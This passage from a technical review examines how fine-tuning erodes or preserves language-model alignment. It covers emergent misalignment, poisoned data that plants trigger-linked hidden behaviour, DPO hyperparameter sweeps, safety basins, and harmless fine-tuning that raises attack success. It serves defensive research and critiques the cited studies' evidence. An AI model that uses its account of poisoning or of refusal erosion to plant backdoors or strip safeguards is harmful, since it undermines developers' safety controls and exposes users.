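*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a boundary affects later fine-tuning. The researchers used a small model and an artificial language in which each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of them labelled "misaligned". They pretrained versions of the model on different proportions of the two kinds. They then treated every version the same way, training it to give only aligned answers and then fine-tuning it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area.

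Askin and colleagues measured how far the misaligned answers carried over to other subject areas. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15 and 18 per cent whether misaligned answers had made up 32.5 or 100 per cent of the pretraining data. On the hardest task, it rose from about 7 to 15 per cent. Early exposure to such answers can therefore make a model respond more to later fine-tuning, even after alignment training has suppressed them. They report no share of misaligned pretraining data at which this effect jumps. The answers had no harmful meaning, so the result may not apply to real misbehaviour.

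Early exposure can also make wanted behaviour last longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* included 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a music dataset in the pretraining of models with 135 million parameters, trained them on the full dataset until they stopped improving, then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Models pretrained on more of the music data forgot less of it during the chemistry fine-tuning, and the benefit increased without a visible jump.

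The theory in the same paper does contain a threshold. It considers a linear network that learns its strongest features first. A feature that appears only in the music data has strength β in that data. If music makes up a share α of the pretraining mix, the feature's strength in the mix is αβ, and the network learns it only if αβ reaches a minimum. If β is 50 and the minimum is 0.5, a share of 1 per cent is enough. Below that share, the network never learns the feature, and later training on music has to alter features that other tasks also use. Fine-tuning on chemistry then overwrites those changes.

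This theory predicts that a model's robustness depends on which side of the threshold it is on. It gives no reason to expect models close to the threshold to be especially fragile. The experiment may show a slope because music involves many features of different strengths, each with its own threshold.

### Training length and schedule

How much a model learns from bad data depends only partly on the share of the training data that is bad. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. For models that customers can fine-tune only through a company's service, where they can't choose an earlier checkpoint, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of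 the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance.

Changing the shape of the learning-rate schedule did not help keep the model aligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice. They compared schedules that lowered the learning rate once along a cosine curve with schedules that raised and lowered it repeatedly, looking for runs that learned the advice at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned. The differences in alignment were small and shrank as the researchers tested more answers. In most cases, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

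The two results are compatible if the loss keeps falling after the model has nearly mastered the task. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop would then prevent the extra learning that causes most of the misalignment. This also complicates comparisons between shares of bad data. In a fixed set of 6,000 examples, 25 per cent is 1,500 bad examples and 75 per cent is 4,500, so a model trained on the larger share also gets three times as much training on bad data.

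### When dilution strengthens bad data

A smaller share of poisoned data is not always safer. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can teach a model a hidden behaviour when mixed with similar clean examples. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest at an intermediate share of poisoned data and nearly absent when the data were all clean or all poisoned.

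Their explanation uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. In the poisoned examples, the training task always occurs together with a trigger, a distinctive feature of the prompt, so either could predict the unwanted trait. The penalty favours the task, which is the stronger feature and so needs a smaller coefficient. The trait then rarely appears when the model is doing something else. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, so the regression links the trait to the trigger instead, and the trait can then appear wherever the trigger does.

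Clarke and colleagues offer this as a simplified hypothesis that doesn't cover every result they found. But if the curve rises and then falls, either raising or lowering the share of such data can bring a model closer to the dangerous share. It also means that a developer can't establish that a batch of data is harmless by training on that batch alone.

### Later training on good examples

A small amount of good data can quickly suppress emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned entirely on insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. In their summary, they estimate that about 200 benign examples are needed. Askin and colleagues also found that, in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, aligned examples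 from almost any subject and task brought misalignment close to zero.

In a broader set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps of this treatment, and the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then passed the usual tests, but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained coding cues.

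The speed of recovery may also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore alignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

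A model's behaviour can change well before the internal representations behind it do. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small transformers learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that used only some of its rules. The way they generated text involving the missing rules soon changed, but their internal representations of those rules faded much more slowly. The paper reports similar results with natural language. If misalignment works the same way, 200 good examples may suppress it while leaving much of what the model learned in place. Further training could then bring the misalignment back more easily than it first arose.

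### Curvature and concentrated data

A dataset's share of the fine-tuning mix also affects how long its effect lasts. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, tests this on Pythia-70M. It varies the "concentration", the share of fine-tuning data in a mix with pretraining data. Each model then trains on pretraining data alone, and its loss on the fine-tuning data shows how much of the new behaviour survives.

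For one step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the Taylor expansion used earlier to estimate forgetting puts the change in the fine-tuning loss at about

−η g·u + ½η² uᵀHu

where u is the gradient of the pretraining loss, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term shows whether the two kinds of data pull the weights in compatible directions. If g·u is positive, a small step that improves the model on pretraining data also improves it on the fine-tuning data. The second term is the effect of curvature.

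Suppose η is 0.01, u has length 1 and g·u is 0.5. The first term lowers the fine-tuning loss by 0.005. With a curvature of 20 along the step, the second term adds only 0.001, so the step helps. With a curvature of 200, it adds 0.01, so the step damages the fine-tuned behaviour even though the two gradients have a positive dot product.

In the experiments, the curvature along these later steps increased smoothly with concentration, with no critical share, and the second term became more important. More concentrated fine-tuning therefore left behaviour that later training could erase more easily. These results concern the average shift in one small model. The roles of the two datasets are reversed in the forgetting estimate by Watts and colleagues. Kalra and colleagues found that the pretraining loss was also most sensitive when the mix contained little web text, so mixing in pretraining data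 may protect both old and new abilities.

This could help explain why Wang's team reversed misalignment so quickly, since they had fine-tuned that model only on insecure code. Misalignment from data with a smaller fraction of insecure code might take longer to remove, but none of these studies compared the two cases.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have applied the same later fine-tuning to models trained just below, at and far above a critical share. The experiments on early exposure come closest, but they showed no jump and did not measure the spread between seeds. Wang's re-alignment test started from a single point, far above the share at which misalignment appeared.

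Such a comparison would need to separate real fragility from the effect of a cut-off. In the earlier example, later training that lowers the average alignment score by 10 points does not visibly change the misalignment rate of a model that starts at 90, but raises the rate from 16 to 50 per cent for a model that starts at 40. Similarly, if different seeds move the average by up to 5 points in either direction, the misalignment rate stays at zero around an average of 90 but ranges from 31 to 69 per cent around an average of 30. Models near the cut-off therefore look more erratic, even though their underlying scores vary no more than the others'.

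A good test would therefore include the average alignment score as well as the misalignment rate, and use at least ten fine-tuning seeds for each share of bad data. It should also measure internal features before the later fine-tuning, because a model trained on 5 per cent bad data and one trained on none can both score zero for misalignment, even though the first already has a more active toxic persona feature. The first model might then need less further bad data to become misaligned.

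## Preference training and random seeds near an abrupt transition

The share of bad data is one fine-tuning setting that may have a boundary. Another is beta (β), a preference-tuning coefficient that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO) that works from a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference, acts as an anchor. For each pair, Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. The loss is

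loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At the start, Δ is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and Δ grows to 5, the loss falls to 0.47.

Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the older objective of maximising reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so in theory a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90 per cent of the time. The loss is then lowest when βΔ is ln 9, or about 2.2, so Δ should reach 22 at a β of 0.1 and 220 at a β of 0.01.

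A short run may never get that far, and β also affects how fast the model moves. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has size βσ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start, so a very small β barely moves the model at all. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that training effectively stops once this gradient falls below some tolerance τ. If β is more than 2τ, the final value is

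Δ = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1)

With τ at 0.0006, close to the fitted value, Δ is 0 at β = 0.001, 424 at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without an adaptive optimiser roughly followed this curve. The distance a model moves can therefore rise and then fall as β increases, without any instability. AdamW partly hides the effect because it rescales the gradients.

### A narrow band in Mistral-7B

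Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for abrupt changes by running DPO on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. All runs of a given model started from the same base checkpoint and lasted 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step. Training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

Pollanen scored the results with 14 short probes, three of which tested logic. A probe's score compares the log-probabilities per token of a right and a wrong answer, and is positive if the model favours the right one. The table gives Mistral's average logic score for part of the sweep, with one run at each β. The preference margin is the quantity that DPO training is designed to increase.

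| β | Logic score | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 5.8 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 6.9 |

The logic score was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. The average step-to-step change in the preference margin, which Pollanen calls roughness, fell by 37 per cent between 0.008 and 0.009. LLaMA's logic score stayed poor throughout the sweep, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly.

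### Whether it is a phase transition

Mistral did not get more answers right when its average logic score became positive. It answered two of the three logic probes correctly at a β of 0.001, where the average was −0.65, but only one in the band where the average was positive. It always got one probe right and another wrong, and it got the third right only at 0.001.

The differences within the band are also about the size of the noise. Over five seeds at β = 0.006, the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13. In the sweep, the scores for β from 0.008 to 0.020 all lie between −0.06 and 0.16. A separate set of five runs at β = 0.010 averaged 0.29, which is higher than any score in the sweep.

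Pollanen reports that the spread in Mistral's logic scores peaked at β = 0.006, as one might expect near a boundary. But five runs at each β are enough to reliably detect only very large differences in variance, and the largest of several noisy estimates will often look like a peak. At β = 0.006, the variance of Mistral's logic score was 27 times that of LLaMA's. This difference is better evidence that the two models differ in sensitivity than that Mistral was near a boundary.

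The drop in roughness comes from a single seed. The preference margin also fell by about a third at the same point, and smaller margins tend to fluctuate less, so the two drops aren't independent. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was highest at 0.020, outside the band. The paper describes the logic score there as strongly negative, but its table gives −0.02.

Random seeds can change results a lot even without an apparent instability boundary. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in their seed, yet the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. By the paper's estimate, detecting its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per setting.

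Pollanen uses "phase transition" loosely, to mean a sharp change with sensitivity to the seed and dependence on the training path. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a stricter definition, which requires some measurable quantity to jump or change its trend at an exact value of a setting. The Mistral results don't meet the stricter definition, and the evidence for a sharp change is weak even by the looser one.

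*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports a clearer switch in small networks trained on artificial tasks where several answers earn the same reward. With a strong enough anchor to the reference model, the networks kept its preferences among those answers. Without one, reinforcement learning made them give a single answer regardless of the earlier text. For GRPO, a common method, the switch came at an anchor strength (β) between 0.003 and 0.02, while internal measures changed smoothly.

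### How a network can get stuck

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on the path it took as well as on its current settings. A network with three weights, all equal to w, can show it. Suppose the network outputs w³, the correct output is 1, and training adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights:

loss = (1 − w³)² + 3λw²

At a λ of 0.3, gradient descent with small steps reaches a useful solution, w = 0.87, if w starts above 0.31. If w starts lower, it shrinks to zero and the network outputs nothing. The useful solution disappears once λ exceeds about 0.47. If λ rises to 0.5 for long enough and then returns to 0.3, w stays near zero, while an identical network kept at 0.3 throughout keeps the useful solution.

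With only two weights, the loss is (1 − w²)² + 2λw² and the network does not get stuck at w = 0. As λ rises to 1, w shrinks continuously to zero, and when λ falls below 1 again, a tiny perturbation is enough for w to grow back.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found similar behaviour in small trained networks. In networks with two hidden layers, the error jumped at a critical penalty. The jump came at a higher penalty when each network started from the previous network's weights than when each started from random weights. Near the jump, some of the networks that started from random weights collapsed and others did not.

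### The test for lasting damage

To test for hysteresis in DPO, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B on two schedules, with five seeds for each. The first schedule was 200 steps at a β of 0.01. The second was 200 steps at a β of 0.02, followed by 200 more at 0.01.

| Probe type | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

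The runs that had been through the higher β did worse on average on all three types, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.76 for the loss in logic. None of the p-values is below 0.017, the threshold set by a standard correction for three tests.

A bigger problem is that the second group trained for twice as long. Without a third group that trains for 400 steps at β = 0.01, we cannot tell whether the higher β or the extra training caused the damage. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure on the model, but in theory it keeps the model closer to the reference model. This makes the extra training a plausible explanation.

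The choice of reference model matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of survey answers typical of Democrats and Republicans, producing 11 models with political leanings from one extreme to the other. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all of them back to the middle, but DPO on a balanced mixture changed their leanings little.

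This is because, when the data favour each of two answers equally often, the DPO loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where the model matches its reference. If the reference is the model from the previous stage, DPO preserves that model's preference between the answers, even without a boundary. If Pollanen's second 200 steps used the already trained model as the reference, the loss would have helped to preserve the damage.

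### How an average hides two groups

Suppose a developer trains ten models that differ only in their seed. Three learn a skill and score 90 per cent on a test of it, while the other seven score 5 per cent. The average is 30.5 per cent, but no model scores close to that. The next table shows what happens as a change in model size or data makes success more common.

| Runs that learn the skill | Average | Median | Standard deviation |
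|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 13.5% | 5% | 27 points |
| 3 of 10 | 30.5% | 5% | 41 points |
| 6 of 10 | 56.0% | 90% | 44 points |
| 9 of 10 | 81.5% | 90% | 27 points |

The average rises steadily, while the median jumps. The spread is widest in the middle, where success and failure are about equally likely. This spread can easily be missed with only a few seeds. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of success, three runs will all have the same outcome 37 per cent of the time, nearly always because all three fail.

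Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The split first appeared in models too small for most seeds to succeed.

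Another experiment used 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, each with its last attention layer and output layer reset to different random values. The copies were trained on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies scored near zero because they did not give a valid option. At 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. When the MMLU share was above 20 per cent, every copy scored around 25 per cent or more. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, not in their knowledge of the subjects.

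At the 10 per cent mix, the two groups were still visible in the loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001), so a cut-off in the scoring does not explain them. The split was not visible in the loss on the training data, which formed one smooth cluster.

More capacity can also widen the spread of results. When Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy on a test of the correct grammatical rule. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned a simpler, wrong rule.

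### Variation now and variation later

Near a threshold like this, the result of the current training stage varies more between seeds. That doesn't necessarily make each finished model less predictable under later fine-tuning. A model that has firmly learned the skill and one that has firmly failed to learn it could both respond consistently.

The three-weight network shows that either outcome is possible. If a later stage raises λ by 0.02, a working network at a λ of 0.30 barely changes, and w falls from 0.87 to 0.86. At 0.46, the same increase makes w fall from 0.70 to zero, but it has no effect on a network that has already collapsed. Closeness to the threshold therefore matters only for networks whose current solution is about to disappear.

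Among these experiments on abrupt transitions, only Pollanen's hysteresis test includes a later training stage. It compares average scores after two training histories, so even with a proper control it would measure the shift in the average score, not the spread of scores.

Training history can affect how a model responds to later fine-tuning even when no instability boundary is involved. Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Republican answers after three training stages had left them favouring Democratic ones. This reversed 28 per cent of the Democratic answers in models that had favoured Democrats after the first stage, 41 per cent in models that had started out neutral, and 83 per cent in models that had first favoured Republicans. Part of the gap may come from differences in how strongly the models favoured Democrats before the Republican fine-tuning, because each group covered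 a range of scores.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) matched their models more closely in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on another 500 million tokens of either web text or text about safety, then gave both versions the same supervised fine-tuning. The two versions then scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Under the same DPO training, which did not target safety, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points in the web-text version and 24.0 in the safety-text version. Each version responded consistently across three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.1 points respectively.

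## Safety training under later fine-tuning

Refusals may have fallen in Lu and colleagues' experiments because fine-tuning moved the weights out of a safe region, within which the model keeps refusing. The edge of this region is a boundary around the finished model's weights, whereas a learning-rate limit or a critical data fraction is a setting of the original training run. A model could therefore train far from any instability and still end up close to the edge of its safe region.

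### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found such a region by randomly changing the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They picked a random direction d, scaled it in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, and tested the model with weights θ + αd, where θ is the original weights. At α = 0.5, the change is half as long as the original weights. For each α, they measured the attack success rate, which is the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

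In all four models, attack success stayed near its original level for small changes to the weights, then rose almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, were instead highest at the original weights and declined gradually in every direction.

A basin with a steep edge could make the results of fine-tuning unpredictable. Suppose the edge is 10 units from the starting weights, and the distance travelled varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If runs travel 7 units on average, about one in 700 leaves the basin. At an average of 10 units half leave, and at 13 units nearly all do. The results are most mixed when a typical run ends near the edge, even though the spread in distance is the same in all three cases. Closeness to a boundary would therefore increase the spread of results, as the hypothesis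 predicts, but that closeness depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights as well as on the starting model. Peng and colleagues list one result per fine-tuning setting, so their experiments do not test this.

### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate), for α between −0.5 and 0.5

Peng and colleagues average VISAGE over three random directions. The definition also includes only points where attack success is below 100 per cent, which, read literally, removes the basin's width from the score. A model for which no attacks succeed up to α = 0.2 and all succeed beyond it would score 100, and so would a model whose basin was twice as wide. Without the restriction, they would score 40 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as the basin's average depth and leave a measure of width to later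 work.

The researchers used only two models to test whether the score predicts damage from fine-tuning. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.3, and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3 or 77.4, depending on the table in the paper. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, attack success was 85.2 per cent for LLaMA2 and 89.2 per cent for Vicuna. After 100 examples, it was 95.4 and 96.7 per cent. LLaMA2 had the higher score and the lower attack success, as expected, but the differences are small, and it was also slightly safer before fine-tuning. When the researchers added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, attack success stayed close to zero in both models, and LLaMA2's weights stayed inside the basin.

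The basin also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. Removing the default prompt from an early Mistral model lowered its VISAGE score from 74 to 21. A safety test with one system prompt may therefore overestimate how much a model's weights can change before it becomes unsafe with a different prompt.

### A basin that is narrow in some directions

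Random weight changes are a gentle test of a large model. Suppose refusals depend on 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights. On average, one seven-millionth of a random change's squared length lies in those directions, so a change of length 1 moves the weights by only about 0.0004 along them. Fine-tuning changes the weights in a structured way, so a much smaller change could take the model out of the basin.

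In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in the weight space of the Llama-2 chat model. The alignment direction runs from the weights of the base model to those of the safety-trained model, and the harmful direction is the change produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model stayed safe over a long distance along the alignment direction but quickly became unsafe along the harmful one. The basin is therefore long and narrow. It must end somewhere along the alignment direction, since moving back by that direction's full length gives the base model, which has had no safety training.

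Yang and colleagues also point out that the harmful and alignment directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0006 (89.96 degrees), compared with 0.0085 (89.5 degrees) for random directions. This is weaker evidence than the difference in how far the model can move before it becomes unsafe, because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

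Their method, AsFT, uses the alignment direction to keep fine-tuning inside the corridor:

loss = task loss + λ × (length of the update's part perpendicular to the alignment direction)²

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, of which between zero and 20 per cent were harmful. Averaged over these mixes, 21.5 per cent of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1 per cent after AsFT, with almost the same accuracy on the new task. When all the examples were harmless, the shares were 2.4 and 1.6 per cent, so most of the benefit came from mixes with harmful data. AsFT's penalty also discourages large updates in general, because most possible updates are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and this may account for part of the improvement.

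### How harmless training could turn towards unsafe weights

If only a few directions matter for safety, harmless fine-tuning seems unlikely to follow them by chance. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a way in which it could still end up there. Their theory has three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** safety depends strongly on a few directions in the space of weights and very little on the rest.
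- **Initial orthogonality:** fine-tuning starts out nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small weight changes. For a small change Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, where F is calculated on examples of safe behaviour.

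The theory treats training as a continuous path, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the weights after a short time have moved by about

−tg + ½t²Hg

The first term continues in the initial direction. The second bends the path, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this can damage safety. Both start at zero. Safety depends only on y, with a safety loss of ½λy², and the fine-tuning loss is −x + cxy. At first this loss slopes only along x, so training appears harmless. Once x has grown, however, the loss also slopes along y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −½ct², which makes the safety loss

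½λ × (½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 800 and c = 0.1, the safety loss is t⁴. It rises from 0.0625 at t = 0.5 to 1 at t = 1, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Doubling the learning rate for the same number of steps has the same effect. If the first gradient had pointed partly along y, the loss would have grown as t², and doubling the time would have multiplied it by only four.

Fourth-power growth in safety loss is smooth, but it can look like a sudden collapse because half of the final loss happens in the last 16 per cent of the run. It would also magnify differences between runs, so that one that goes 10 per cent further than another ends with 46 per cent more safety loss. Fourth-power growth could therefore explain both effects without an instability boundary.

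### Weak points in the theory

The fourth-power law is a lower bound on the safety loss, and its proof has a gap. Springer, Lee and colleagues subtract an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ at short times and a hundred times larger at t = 0.01. Unless the error term is very small, the bound at short times is consistent with no safety loss at all. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. At long times, the approximation to the path breaks down. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee fourth-power growth, though it may still occur in real models.

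The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues show that their result still holds in this case only if the curvature coupling is stronger than the effect of the rotation. They describe safety loss as inevitable when the conditions are met, but they did not measure the coupling in a language model because doing so would take too much computing power.

Their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B support the low-rank sensitivity condition, since a few directions accounted for most of the Fisher matrix in both models. The researchers fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, and another language model scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, the average score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for LLaMA. Two LLaMA models fine-tuned on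 harmless data with LoRA each scored 1.10, so harmless fine-tuning doesn't always reduce safety.

They also calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each run's total weight change. In full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm. It failed on a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that an earlier study had selected for their harmful effect. Training on these raised the LLaMA model's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not clearly separate the datasets. A developer can calculate it only after fine-tuning the model. None of the experiments measured how safety loss grows with training time, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

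### Flat after safety training, sharper after fine-tuning

The theory of alignment collapse assumes that a safety-trained model already has sharp safety-relevant directions. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training makes this geometry much flatter, and that harmless fine-tuning then sharpens part of it again.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. After this training, neither model complied with any harmful request in the test. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table gives attack success as a percentage, averaged over two seeds. ASAM is a version of SAM that adjusts to the scale of the weights, and here the researchers used it during the harmless fine-tuning.

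| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 instructions, full fine-tuning | After 100, LoRA | After 100, ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 63.3 |
| Llama | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 24.5 |

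With full fine-tuning, only the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples ended up safer than the same model without them. A perfect score before fine-tuning therefore predicted the score afterwards poorly. LoRA gave the best protection at this scale, but attack success still rose to between 9 and 59 per cent after fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions.

Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals in each part of the network. Safety training had made it about 100 times smaller in most layers. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on 100 instructions, it rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer but kept falling in the middle layers. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the corresponding eigenvalue for those questions only 1.2-fold.

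The two accounts partly agree, since Guo and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate the safety geometry. Curvature can be small in absolute terms and still be concentrated in a few directions. But if sharpness in the last layer can increase tenfold in 25 steps, calculations based on the starting weights will soon be out of date. The results also show the limits of the quadratic estimate used earlier for forgetting. These models began in a flat region for refusals, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made them comply with most harmful requests.

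The sharpening could be a result of weaker refusals as well as a cause. Guo and colleagues' version of the Fisher matrix averages squared gradients for the correct answer. If a refusal consists of one token with probability p, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the squared gradient 100 times smaller, even if nothing else about the network changes. Fine-tuning that lowers p will make the squared gradient larger again. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the opposite trends in the middle and last layers.

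Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that its last layers no longer turn this signal into a refusal. Refusals were easy to restore, which supports their explanation. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without more training, starting each reply with an apology lowered attack success from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model trained with 10,000 extra safety examples.

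Another of their tests is less convincing. Replacing the final layer's output in the damaged model with the safe model's output restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal over compliance. Almost no computation follows the final layer, so this replacement would restore most of that preference wherever in the model the damage began. The damage also went beyond safety, as the same Llama model's MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 47.2 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 instructions.

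### A smooth decline in image models

Experiments on image generators suggest that safety can decline without a jump. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 methods for stopping Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, from producing harmful pictures. After fine-tuning on ordinary photographs and captions, many of the protected models produced harmful images again. Their image quality improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the problem.

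Alam and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for some of these methods. Higher rates did more damage, but the decline was smooth and the ranking of the methods did not change. This suggests that a sharp edge found by randomly changing a model's weights need not appear as a sharp boundary in a fine-tuning setting. The comparison is loose because diffusion models and language models have different architectures and learn safety in different ways. The sweep also used a single seed, so it does not show whether the spread across seeds changes with the learning rate.

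Alam and colleagues define robustness as 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in harmfulness, so a model that doesn't change should score 0.5. One method, SalUn, scored 0.726. That score would require harmfulness to fall by about one percentage point, which is impossible from the reported level of 0.2 per cent. The ranking of the methods is therefore more useful than the size of the scores.

### More safety data

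Training on more safety examples may make refusals last longer, but the evidence is mixed. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-2-7B preference training on 22,500 to 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Attacks then succeeded 33 per cent of the time with the smallest set and 15 per cent with the largest. These figures show the effect of more data alone, without LoX, the separate method they apply after safety training.

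LoX strengthens the most important part of the change that safety training made. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model. It splits the difference into components ordered by size and adds the largest ones to the model again:

new weights = safety-trained weights + α × (largest components of the safety change)

For LLaMA-2 trained on 65,600 safety examples, Perin and colleagues used the top six components and α = 1.25, which scaled those components to 2.25 times their original size. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after three kinds of fine-tuning, first without LoX and then with it. The adversarial data are designed to weaken refusals.

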